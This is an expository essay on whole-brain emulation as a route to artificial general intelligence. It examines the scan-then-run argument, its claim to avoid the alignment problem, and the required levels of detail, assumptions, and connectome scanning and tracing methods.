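# Whole-brain emulation as a route to artificial general intelligence: the scan-then-run argument and its claim to avoid the alignment problem

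## The argument and where it came from

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a copy of a particular brain as software. The Oxford researchers Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe the basic idea as scanning the structure of one brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Enthusiasts often call this "uploading". Nobody has done it for a human being or a mouse. An emulation of a human brain would think about as well as the person scanned, without its builders having to work out how thinking works. Some people therefore see emulation as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Some also see it as a safe route, since the machine would in some sense be a person.

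Brains process information with neurons, cells that send electrical signals down long thin branches. One neuron passes its signal to another at a junction called a synapse. How strongly the signal affects the receiving neuron differs from synapse to synapse and changes as the brain learns. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, as Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer*, and a single neuron often connects to thousands of others. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them.

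### The argument in premises

The scan-then-run argument goes like this:

1. Human brains are generally intelligent.
2. What a brain does follows from its physical parts and from local rules, that is, rules for how each part changes in response to the parts it interacts with.
3. People can scan the parts of a particular brain and learn the rules.
4. A computer can run the resulting model.
5. So a computer can be generally intelligent.

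Starting from a human brain is attractive because hardly anyone disputes that human brains are generally intelligent. The argument depends more on its claim about local rules, which the economist Robin Hanson defended early and clearly in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Hanson imagines dividing the brain into small units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells), each with a limited set of internal states and a limited number of ways to affect its neighbours. A modeller then needs a "good enough" account of how each unit's state changes as others act on it. Hanson says this account "may be hard to find", but he expects it to exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because brain states are stable against small disturbances. People keep their memories and habits when they have a fever or drink coffee, so a model should not need every molecule in the right place.

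Scanning a brain's parts and learning the rules they follow are separate tasks. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted online, compares scanning to reading out the weights of an artificial neural network, the numbers set by training. It calls the other task, finding out how neurons compute and change over time, "functionalization". Without those rules, even a perfect scan provides only a detailed, static record of the brain.

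To argue that a computer could run a brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom appeal to the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, can compute anything that a physical process can compute. If brain activity is a computation in that sense, a computer can in principle carry it out. They note that this leaves open whether anyone could build a machine capable of doing so in practice. They also need to assume what they call scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, a summary of the finer processes is enough.

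Anyone who thinks the brain is a physical system whose behaviour a computer could calculate will find it hard to deny that whole-brain emulation is possible. The argument is much weaker as a plan, because a scan that is too coarse or an unnoticed rule in how the brain works could be enough to make the emulation fail.

Copying one brain also doesn't quite cover the full range of human work, since a copy of a contract lawyer starts with only that lawyer's skills. Hanson argues that further copies can learn other trades, because someone will lend a copy the money for training if the trade pays well enough.

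### What proponents hope to save

Proponents say that copying a brain lets builders avoid having to design a mind's architecture, explain consciousness, or solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people want or value. The premises above bear fairly directly on the design claim, but they include nothing about consciousness or good values, so the other two claims need separate support.

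Hanson compares uploading to "porting" a program, which means moving it to a new kind of computer without rewriting it. A programmer can do this without understanding the program, provided they understand the language it is written in. Sandberg and Bostrom make the same point about the brain. They argue that emulation mostly requires knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals, rather than why it is organised that way. But they concede that some understanding of function is necessary. Researchers need theories to work out which data matter, and they need to know something about the brain's higher-level behaviour to test whether a copy is working.

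The argument holds that a builder can reproduce consciousness without explaining it. Sandberg and Bostrom think it entirely possible that scientists could learn everything about the brain's parts and their interactions and still have no insight into how these produce consciousness or intelligence. If rhythmic firing across many neurons turns out to tie concepts together in the mind, for example, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm whether or not anyone knows what it is for. This is a good reason to expect intelligent behaviour from a copy, but it does not settle whether the copy has experiences. Hanson grants that some people will doubt that an upload feels anything, and replies only that it must act as if it does. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation could do a human job even if no strong metaphysical assumption holds, but could be conscious only if the same mental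 state can exist in different physical materials.

The alignment claim is about how the machine behaves once it is running, regardless of what its builders understand. A person's values help to explain what the person does, so a copy that acts as the person would act has those values too, and nobody has to write them down. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) records Maria Avramidou of Oxford arguing that successful emulations should have the same values as biological humans, so nobody needs to specify their initial values. This argument covers only the initial values, and Avramidou's main subject was how values might drift afterwards.

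A copy might also be accurate enough to be intelligent but still not be the same person. Hanson expected most early attempts to go mad because their makers would get details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. If he is right, someone could show that a copy would be intelligent and still be far from showing that emulation avoids the alignment problem.

### Copying and imitating

The argument depends on the machine being a fairly strict copy of the brain. Researchers in the field distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, though it may use quite different means to produce them. An emulation also reproduces the system's internal chain of cause and effect, at some chosen level of detail.

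*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, whereas a true emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there isn't one. The diary holds too little information to determine how the writer's brain works, because many different inner workings would fit the same text.

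Sandberg and Bostrom thought that even a recording of someone's sensory experiences and actions over a whole lifetime was unlikely to be enough. They estimated that such a recording would contain less than 2 × 10^14 bits. The brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, and there is also the question of which neurons the synapses join, out of some 10^22 possible pairings.

Sandberg and Bostrom also define the distinction formally. Suppose a system's state x(t) changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for an input I, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the original if the same inputs and a closely matching starting state lead to the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the original if, in addition, relabelling the states one for one turns f into F.

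No model of a brain is likely to meet that standard exactly. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until two runs look nothing alike. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest settling for a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a model couldn't predict what the original would say on a given day, but it would behave in ways the original might have.

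The distinction matters for safety as well as for intelligence. A simulation that fits a person's past behaviour may act differently from that person in situations unlike any in the record. A very powerful machine would face many such situations, and those are where we would most want its values to hold.

### From uploading to AI safety

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of whole-brain emulation to 1929, when the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts, with no break in consciousness. The first careful analysis, they say, was a 1989 technical report by Ralph Merkle, who predicted that a complete analysis of the cellular wiring of something as large as a human brain was "only a few decades away". At about the same time, Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* described neuron-by-neuron replacement for a popular readership.

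In his 1994 essay, which was mostly about economics, Hanson considered what would happen if designing an intelligent machine from scratch proved to be one of the hardest tasks people had ever taken on, and copying brains succeeded first. Uploads could then copy themselves, and wages in a trade would fall towards the lowest that any one upload would accept. Hanson, one of the clearest early proponents of uploading, also thought that fast, cheap copying would make Darwinian selection a powerful force on human values again, so he did not expect those values to stay the same.

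On 26 and 27 May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, held a workshop on whether emulation was feasible. Hanson and Merkle both took part. The organisers kept ethics, personal identity and theories of mind off the agenda to concentrate on the science and engineering. Sandberg and Bostrom then wrote the 2008 roadmap, which sets out levels of success from a parts list up to a copy that counts as the same person. They tried to list the proposal's untested assumptions so that it would be open to refutation. Their reasons for studying emulation included neuroscience, economic impact, back-up copies of people and the chance to test philosophical theories, but not protection against dangerous AI.

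Safety was Anna Salamon's main reason for favoring emulation in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. She argued that most designs for powerful AI would have goals fatal to humanity, and that emulated people were better understood. "They have our values," she told the audience, before conceding that this has downsides and showing a picture of marching soldiers.

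In May 2024 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds early-stage technology, brought about sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders to Berkeley because AGI had come to seem closer. The organisers wanted to know whether anyone could speed up emulation and related work enough to matter. Participants distinguished "hi-fi" emulation, which starts from a detailed map of the brain, from "lo-fi" emulation, which fits a machine-learning model to large recordings of behaviour and brain activity. Some of the lo-fi proposals look closer to the diary model than to a copy. The workshop also covered brain–computer interfaces and attempts to build human social instincts into ordinary AI.

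Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2025 and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation. Like the organisers in 2007, they leave ethics and consciousness aside. They mention alignment as one of several motives, after basic neuroscience and testing treatments, and say only that AI with a brain-like architecture might make the problem easier.

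### Three hopes about safety

People who say that emulation would make AI safe can mean at least three different things, and each needs different things to go right.

Some mean that the emulated person would itself be the AGI. Participants at the Berkeley workshop listed "solves alignment" as a benefit of hi-fi emulation, on the grounds that sufficiently faithful copies of humans are aligned with humans. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Michael Andregg (2026) makes a similar promise on behalf of the company Eon Systems, writing that a successful upload should feel like you, keep up with AI, and be aligned "with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". (Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* criticizes the "upload" label.) That promise covers only alignment with the person scanned. Whether the copy would be safe for everyone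 else depends on whom the builders choose to scan and on whether the copy stays the same after they speed it up or edit it.

In Salamon's more modest proposal, emulation is a temporary stage, because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than ordinary ones. The hope is that they would use their speed to do it carefully. In Salamon's example, a project with a four-year lead runs its staff a thousand times faster than normal, which gives them four thousand years of working time before rivals catch up. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue about a plan by the researcher known as davidad, contains a similar proposal to "simply" run alignment researchers faster. Its organiser suggests that an upload of human origin might come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model doing the same job.

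The arithmetic makes the plan look somewhat better than it is. These researchers would have four thousand years to think but only four years' worth of computing for experiments, because computers would seem a thousand times slower to them. Salamon counts the slower computers as an advantage because they make the AI programs under study easier to keep track of. That seems right for supervision, but less so for research that depends on large experiments.

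The remaining hope is to study an emulation to learn about human values. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* briefly mentions that emulations could provide a "ground-truth" for human values, and participants at Berkeley thought hi-fi emulation would be a powerful way to study the brain mechanisms behind prosocial behaviour. Nobody would have to put the emulation in charge of anything, and a partial one might be enough. But someone would have to work out which features of the model are the values and how to build them into a different machine, which takes the kind of understanding that copying was meant to make unnecessary.

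One objection applies whichever of these a project aims for. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that a project is much more likely to solve between 5% and 95% of the problem than to finish, and that what it learns would be used to make ordinary AI more capable. Salamon also saw that faster hardware, better brain imaging and better computational neuroscience all help people who want to build brain-like AI, and was unsure whether these advances would help them or emulation projects more.

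Schons, who led the 2025 report, took up emulation mainly for safety reasons, thinking that AI models might act more in line with human values if people could transfer thought and behaviour into them directly from brains. Schons is now "less certain about this assumption" because AI is developing so fast, and gives other reasons for the work, such as running some medical experiments digitally and learning how the firing of neurons relates to personality and consciousness. Schons expects the first human brain on a computer "likely in the next few decades". If a designed AGI arrived long before then, an emulated AGI or a team of emulated safety researchers would be of little use, though an emulation might still be worth having as an example of human values.

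## Deciding what must be copied

Anyone who wants to copy a brain first has to decide how much detail to copy. A model of every atom would leave nothing out, but nobody could scan a brain that finely or run the result. A model of only the average activity of large regions would be easy to run, but would probably lose most of what the person knows.

The formal definition of emulation requires the copy's state to change by the same rule as the brain's, but somebody still has to choose what a "state" includes. The state could be which neurons are firing, the voltage along every branch of every neuron, or the position of every protein.

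### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom set out the options on a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at the 2007 Oxford workshop.

| Levels | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Information processing in the style of classic AI (1), brain regions and the links between them (2), or the average activity of neurons and groups of neurons (3) |
| 4–6 | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses (4), plus voltages, currents and ion channels, the pores that let charged particles into and out of a cell (5), plus the concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell (6) |
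| 7–9 | Proteins and gene activity (7), plus the way proteins join into complexes (8), plus where in the cell those complexes sit (9) |
| 10–11 | Single molecules (10), plus quantum interactions within and between them (11) |

Each step down the scale takes more computing power and more data, but less understanding. To build a level 1 model, a modeller would have to know what each part of the mind does and how it does it. Near the bottom, a modeller needs mostly basic physics, which scientists already know well, and an enormous number of simple facts about where each molecule is. So whether builders can copy a brain without understanding it depends partly on how finely they can scan it and how much they can compute.

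In an informal poll, the workshop attendees generally agreed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. They thought this would require a scan with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Some of the thinnest parts of a neuron are 50 nanometres across or less, and a coarser scan would lose track of them. Two participants were more hopeful about simpler models. Two others thought the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, because nobody would yet know what was safe to leave out. Fiala thought that capturing what makes one brain different from another would require at least level 4, and that a full account of how neurons compute would probably require level 6 or finer.

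The poll covered a small group, many of them already interested in making emulation work, and they had no working emulation to check their guesses against. One participant was Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation". In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Koene said it was "strictly a hunch" that no single level would be enough. He expected builders to collect most of their data at one level and finer detail in some places, for example to distinguish types of synaptic receptor. He thought it less likely that anyone would need to map every protein in a whole brain, as long as researchers had studied proteins thoroughly in representative samples.

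In 2025 it was still unknown which details of a brain an emulation must copy. Zanichelli and colleagues say that glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, signalling peptides and direct electrical links between neurons may be necessary, and they regard the question as strictly empirical. They want researchers to collect everything they can from the same individual worms, fish and flies, and then find out which details a model can do without. Their summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), adds that scientists must answer this before moving up to mammalian brains. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) treats the choice of detail as a trade-off between a model's performance and the cost of gathering the data and running it, and proposes using functional tests to guide that choice. This seems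 more sensible than looking for one correct level of detail, although it requires somebody to decide what the copy is for.

### How good the copy has to be

Sandberg and Bostrom also rank the kinds of success a project could have, starting with a parts list (1a) and a complete scan (1b), which together make a brain database (2). None of these is an emulation. A functional brain emulation (3) produces the kind of basic activity any brain produces, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A species-generic emulation (4) shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn whatever people can learn, without being anyone in particular. An individual emulation (5) keeps most of the memories and skills of the person scanned.

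The last three achievements are harder to define. An emulation might fill a human social role, for example by doing every task in some job (6a). It might have the same kind of conscious experiences as the original (6b), or it might count as the same person (6c). Sandberg and Bostrom don't think it is obvious how these three relate to one another, or whether an emulation that succeeded at levels 4 and 5 would also achieve any of them.

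AGI needs level 6a. Muehlhauser used the same criterion when interviewing Koene, to set aside consciousness and personal identity. AGI may not need level 5, because a generic emulation with a human capacity to learn could learn a job from scratch. The alignment claim needs something like level 5, since it depends on copying the values of a particular person whom the builders have reason to trust. Even level 5 might not be enough, because it requires only that the emulation's activity be more like the original brain's than like any other brain's, and a copy of a kind person that had lost half of that person's patience could meet that standard.

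Modellers can also decide what to leave out by using Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard, that a model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. A detail whose effect is smaller than the noise shouldn't matter to the person. This rule works well for random errors, which tend to cancel out, but less well for errors that always go in the same direction, which add up. If every synapse in a model strengthened slightly too much each time it changed, each error would be too small to notice, but after a year the copy could be a very different person.

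### What the plan assumes

Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions behind brain emulation and think that attempts to build an emulation would test many of them. The first assumption, computability, is that either a computer can calculate everything the brain does, or the parts it can't calculate make no difference to behaviour. To refute this, someone would have to show that people's behaviour depends on a physical process that no Turing machine can compute.

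The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis has argued that emulation is incomputable because the most important features of consciousness come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. When Muehlhauser raised this, Koene replied that the argument lacked demonstrated evidence. He added that the brain has many ways of making its activity more predictable, such as having redundant groups of neurons carry the same pattern, so that its regions can communicate reliably. Koene's position is stronger, because an unpredictable system can still be computable, as with the weather, which is chaotic but which computers simulate every day.

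The second assumption, which the roadmap calls "non-organicism", is that builders don't need to understand the brain as a whole. It would be false if a model with the right parts, correctly connected, still failed to behave like a brain until its builders added a further rule about the whole. In practice, researchers would struggle to tell such a model from one that was missing a part.

Scale separation, the assumption that a summary can replace the finest processes, matters most for choosing a level. Sandberg and Bostrom explain it by comparing a laser with a turbulent fluid. In a laser, huge numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field to produce patterns of light, called modes, that grow and fade. A physicist can simulate the modes accurately without following the atoms. In a turbulent fluid, small swirls keep affecting large ones, so nobody can predict the large-scale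 flow without simulating the small scale.

The brain might have a scale separation at the synapse, meaning that a simple model of how each synapse affects signals could stand in for all its chemistry. Or the separation might be lower down, so that a modeller could ignore individual molecules but would still need their concentrations. Some evidence against scale separation comes from experiments that influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons, which shows that very small disturbances can sometimes change behaviour. That is a problem for models that average over groups of neurons, but much less of one for a level 4 model, which follows each neuron separately. Refuting scale separation altogether would require showing that, at every level above the atom, finer processes change behaviour in ways that no summary captures. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain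 emulation is infeasible if there is no scale separation.

Two further assumptions are practical. The first is that researchers can understand the parts at the chosen level well enough to simulate them accurately. A common type of neuron whose responses they could not explain, however carefully they measured them, would count against this. The second is that people can build a computer able to run the model. That would probably be impossible for a whole human brain if faithful behaviour depended on quantum interactions between molecules.

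The last assumption, brain-centredness, is that accurate behaviour requires simulating only the brain and some parts of the body. It would be false if people's behaviour depended on fine details of organs all over the body. Koene thought it odd to list this as an assumption, because builders can choose how much of the body to emulate. That seems right if the question is only whether emulation is possible, but every organ they have to include adds to the scanning and modelling.

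These assumptions are harder to refute together than one at a time. If an experiment shows that level 5 leaves out something important, a defender can move to level 6 or 7. But each move makes the brain harder to scan and the model harder to run. The plan fails if the coarsest model that still behaves like the person is too detailed to build.

### Copying without understanding

Hanson's comparison of brain emulation to porting a program makes it seem plausible that nobody would have to design a mind. Emulators of old games consoles also make this seem plausible, because they reproduce what a console's processor and memory do and can then run games that the emulators' programmers never studied.

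*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes a case that looks even more like scanning a brain. A team of enthusiasts dissolved the casing of an early Atari console's processor and photographed the chip through a microscope. They used the images to work out how all 3,510 transistors were connected, then wrote a simulator that tracks the voltage on every wire. The simulated chip could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

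Jonas and Kording then studied this chip as neuroscientists study brains. In one test, they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. Those transistors did simple jobs such as helping to add numbers, but a careless researcher might have called one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Even with perfect data and several standard methods, Jonas and Kording came nowhere near explaining how the processor works.

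The study gives some support to the scan-then-run argument, although it is usually taken as a warning to neuroscientists. People had copied the chip successfully without using the methods that failed to explain it. But they already knew what a transistor does, and the chip has only one type, which always gives the same output for the same input. A human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and they are noisy and much more complicated. Jonas and Kording point out that existing methods can't recover each neuron's input-output behaviour along with the wiring.

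Koene's main criticism of the 2008 roadmap is that it concentrated on scanning the brain's structure and did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does by measuring the signals that go in and come out. He told Muehlhauser that the people involved mostly agreed it wasn't really a roadmap for this reason. His model for system identification is Ted Berger's work on an artificial version of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Berger fits mathematical functions to recorded patterns of firing. Koene would divide the brain into many small pieces, identify the function of each and put them back together.

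This is a serious objection to the roadmap, but it doesn't show that anyone has to understand minds. A researcher can fit a function to a piece of brain tissue without knowing what the tissue is for. The objection does make the job bigger. Koene thinks builders will probably need a great many recordings from living brains as well as a scan. But they would need little more understanding than Sandberg and Bostrom already conceded was necessary.

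Steven Byrnes, who studies how AGI might work if it resembled the brain, thinks copying will require much more understanding than that. One of his arguments is about speed. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he points out that a laptop can multiply numbers directly or by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them, which takes orders of magnitude longer. Byrnes later added an example from a 2011 article about games consoles. One programmer struggled to get a perfectly faithful emulator of the Super Nintendo to run at full speed on a computer with a clock a thousand times faster than the console's. Rougher emulators had run well on ordinary PCs in the 1990s, with patches for some games. A program that simulated every transistor couldn't run Pong, a game from 1972, at full speed on the fastest computer available in 2011.

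If a brain is like this, understanding its algorithms would greatly reduce the computing an emulation needs, but that doesn't mean understanding has to come first. Byrnes guesses that simulating neurons might take about a hundred times as much computing as running the brain's learning algorithms directly, though he says he gives no justification for the figure. That is a large difference, but the PCs in his own example sped up by about that much between the 1990s and 2011. Slowness looks like a decisive objection only if the builders have to simulate the brain at something like the level of single molecules.

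Byrnes makes a stronger argument in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. When a baby mammal suckles, certain neurons in its mother's brain fire together every few minutes, sending a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood. A programmer could imitate this by writing an instruction to release a pulse every few minutes, but researchers took decades to explain how the individual neurons produce the pulses. They found that the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and that these chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue instead of crossing synapses.

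Those researchers knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to reproduce, and the cells were unusually easy to study. People copying a whole brain without understanding it would mostly lack both advantages. If their model produced the wrong behaviour, they would have little idea which of its parts was wrong.

A defender of copying can point out that the researchers succeeded, and by 2008 had a model that produced the pulses from the behaviour of individual cells. The case for copying then depends on how many such puzzles the brain contains. Copying looks efficient if the brain builds a great variety of circuits from a few kinds of parts. Byrnes, however, suspects that it has about as many kinds of odd parts as kinds of circuits, perhaps hundreds or a few thousand of each. One such part is a junction in the thalamus where three neurons meet instead of two, and one of them sends its output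 through a dendrite.

Hanson is more optimistic. In a passage from *The Age of Em*, quoted in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he argues that evolution shaped brains to process signals reliably, so the features that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from everything else going on in the cell. Artificial ears and eyes already work because engineers could pick out the relevant signals. This is some evidence for Hanson's view, but not much, because an artificial ear passes signals to a living brain that can learn to make sense of them, whereas an emulation has to replace the brain as well.

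A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a way to avoid the problem. Researchers would fill a mouse's enclosure with cameras and sensors, then train an artificial neural network to make a simulated mouse behave like the real one. The result might well be convincing, but the network might not work the way the mouse's brain does. Unless someone could show that it did, it would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

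If Byrnes is right, copying loses much of its appeal as a safe route, because builders who understood the brain's learning algorithms well enough to emulate a person could also use those algorithms to build an AI that wasn't a copy of anyone. Byrnes would prefer an upload that nobody understood, since people could run it but couldn't easily redesign it, but he doesn't expect anyone to be able to make one.

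### A minimum standard

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) propose a minimum standard for what counts as an emulation in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their report. A "minimal brain emulation" must include approximately all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses and represent the different cell types. It must also model each neuron as at least a single point that adds up its inputs and fires, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. This standard is close to level 4 on the 2008 scale.

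The list doesn't include plasticity, the changes in the brain by which it learns, or neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. A human emulation could therefore meet the standard yet be unable to learn a new job, or perhaps even to remember a conversation the next day. Such an emulation would fall short of AGI and of the species-generic emulation that Sandberg and Bostrom describe, which has a full human capacity to learn. Zanichelli and colleagues intend the standard only as a starting point, and say a model can meet it without being accurate.

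The report and the website also differ slightly on how much of a brain counts as a whole one. The report requires more than 90% of neurons for a whole-brain recording, while the website requires at least 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. In a human brain, even the stricter figure would allow more than four billion neurons to be missing. It matters which ones are missing, because a model could count as a whole brain without the hypothalamus, which takes up less than 1% of the brain but helps to control hunger, stress and sexual behaviour.

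## Scanning a whole brain

Every level of detail seriously proposed for emulating a human brain includes a map of its synapses. The only known way to make such a map is to take a dead brain apart. Researchers have done this for worms and flies, and for small pieces of mouse and human brain, so they have some evidence for estimating what it would take to map a whole human brain.

### Preserving, cutting and tracing

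Researchers preserve an animal's brain by pumping fixing chemicals through its blood vessels as the animal dies. They take the brain out and stain it, usually with a heavy metal such as osmium that makes cell membranes show up under an electron microscope. Then they cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and photograph each one. Some instruments instead photograph the face of an uncut block, remove a thin layer with a diamond knife or a beam of charged particles, and photograph the surface underneath.

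Software lines up the pictures and follows each neuron from one picture to the next, which gives a three-dimensional shape for every cell. It also marks the synapses. People then check and correct the result, a step called proofreading.

The images must be sharp enough to trace the thinnest axons (the long branches that carry a neuron's output) and to show the 20-to-30-nanometre gap between two neurons at a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers usually want voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, 10 to 20 nanometres across.

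No known method can image a living brain in that much detail. Visible light can't normally separate details less than about 250 nanometres apart, and brain tissue scatters it so much that microscopes can pick out individual cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Functional MRI covers the whole brain, but even its finest pictures are thousands of times too coarse. X-rays pass through much thicker tissue, but the high doses needed for fine detail can damage it. Electron microscopes need a thin slice or an exposed surface. Someone may find a better technique, but it would have to get petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) out of a working brain without harming it.

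Anyone who wanted a copy of themselves would therefore have to die first, or die in the process. But a preserved brain doesn't move or change its wiring, so researchers can spend years on it. For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues consider mapping mammalian brains difficult but not fundamentally limited, whereas they doubt anyone will soon record every neuron in a living brain.

### Electron and expansion microscopy

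Electron microscopes produced nearly all of today's connectomes. The fastest microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan in parallel. In short bursts they can record 3.6 billion voxels a second, but maintenance and sample changes lower the average to between 100 and 200 million.

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can distinguish molecules that were too close together before. Researchers soak a slice of brain in chemicals that set into a gel, attach the tissue's molecules to the gel, and add water. The gel swells and pulls the molecules apart fairly evenly.

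Tavakoli and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, used this approach to trace all the cells in a piece of mouse cortex. Their method, LICONN, expands the tissue about sixteen times in each direction and stains all its proteins, so that the outlines of the cells stand out. The piece measured 396 by 109 by 22 micrometres, or about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and imaging that much tissue takes about six and a half hours. Zanichelli and colleagues judge the tracing about as accurate as the best work with electron microscopes.

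| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
| Finest detail | Under 10 nanometres across a section; in depth, usually the thickness of a section | About 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth |
| Average speed of one microscope | 100–200 million voxels a second | About 17 million voxels a second |
| Price of one microscope | $0.5–10 million | A few hundred thousand dollars |
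| What it shows | The shapes of cells, their membranes and their synapses | The shapes of cells and synapses, plus any proteins the researchers choose to label |

Electron images show the shape of a synapse but not which receptors it has. Receptors are proteins on the receiving neuron that respond to chemicals the sending neuron releases. Different types produce different effects, so two synapses that look the same can do quite different things. In expanded tissue, researchers can locate particular proteins by attaching fluorescent antibodies to them. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled proteins that mark the sending and receiving sides of synapses, which let them distinguish synapses that excite a neuron from those that inhibit it. They also trained a model to predict the locations of some of these proteins from the general stain alone, which could make several rounds of staining unnecessary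 in a larger brain.

Expansion looks more promising for emulation, because a builder needs to know what the synapses do. But it is further from scanning a whole brain. A mouse brain is about 500,000 times larger than the LICONN sample, and nobody has shown that researchers can expand a whole brain evenly enough to fit all the pieces back together. A human brain expanded sixteenfold in each direction would fill nearly five cubic metres.

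Expanding tissue even further is useful mainly for small samples. *Thousandfold Expansion Microscopy* (Del Valle Batalla, 2026) describes a June 2026 preprint in which researchers expanded specimens more than a thousandfold, potentially enough to see the individual building blocks of a protein with a standard microscope. A human brain a thousand times larger in each direction would fill more than a million cubic metres, but the technique would suit Koene's idea of studying proteins in representative samples.

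X-ray imaging is much faster than either method but so far too coarse. A consortium called SYNAPSE, which uses about ten particle accelerators as X-ray sources, has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, scanning a human brain would take a little over two years. The consortium is aiming for a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is enough to show where cells are and where their long branches go, but not individual synapses. One proposal, so far only theoretical, is to expand the tissue before X-raying it.

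### Finding and correcting the mistakes

Tracing software makes two kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into several pieces, and a merge joins parts of different neurons. In an emulation, a split would disconnect a neuron from every synapse beyond the break, and a merge would let signals pass between cells that have no connection.

Even rare mistakes are a serious problem because neurons are so long. At one picture every 20 nanometres, an axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 pictures. If the software loses track of an axon once in every 50,000 pictures on average, its chance of following this one to the end is (1 − 1/50,000)^50,000, or about 37%. For an axon one centimetre long, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Some human axons are much longer, running from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

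So people have to check the tracing, which takes far more work in mammals than in flies. Schons puts the time at 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) notes that proofreaders in one large project made more than a million corrections to about 1,500 mouse neurons, an average of nearly 700 per neuron.

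PATHFINDER, a system that Google released in 2025, automates much of this work. It proposes many ways to join fragments into neurons. A neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons then scores each proposal, viewed over a wider area, by how much it resembles a real cell. On high-quality electron images, PATHFINDER let people proofread 84 times as much tissue in a given time. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that adding artificial neurons to the training data has since made the system faster and more accurate. A network trained on typical neurons might, however, "correct" a real one with an odd shape. That would matter more to someone copying a particular person than to someone studying how brains usually work.

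E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. In *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) compare ordinary tracing to finding your way on a black-and-white subway map with millions of lines. Their method, PRISM, in effect colours the lines. Viruses carry genes for 18 protein tags into the brain while the animal is alive, and each infected neuron makes a random selection of them. This gives up to 2^18, or 262,144, combinations, which serve as barcodes. After the animal dies, researchers expand the tissue fivefold and stain it repeatedly to see which tags each piece of neuron contains. If the pieces on either side of a gap have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same cell.

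Park and colleagues tested PRISM on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus. They could follow a neuron about eight times as far before making a mistake as with a single fluorescent label, and they reconnected branches across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. These results are impressive, but a single label is a weaker baseline than the best tracing from electron images. The results also apply only to neurons that the viruses had infected, and viruses injected into the blood have so far reached 5% to 20% of brain cells.

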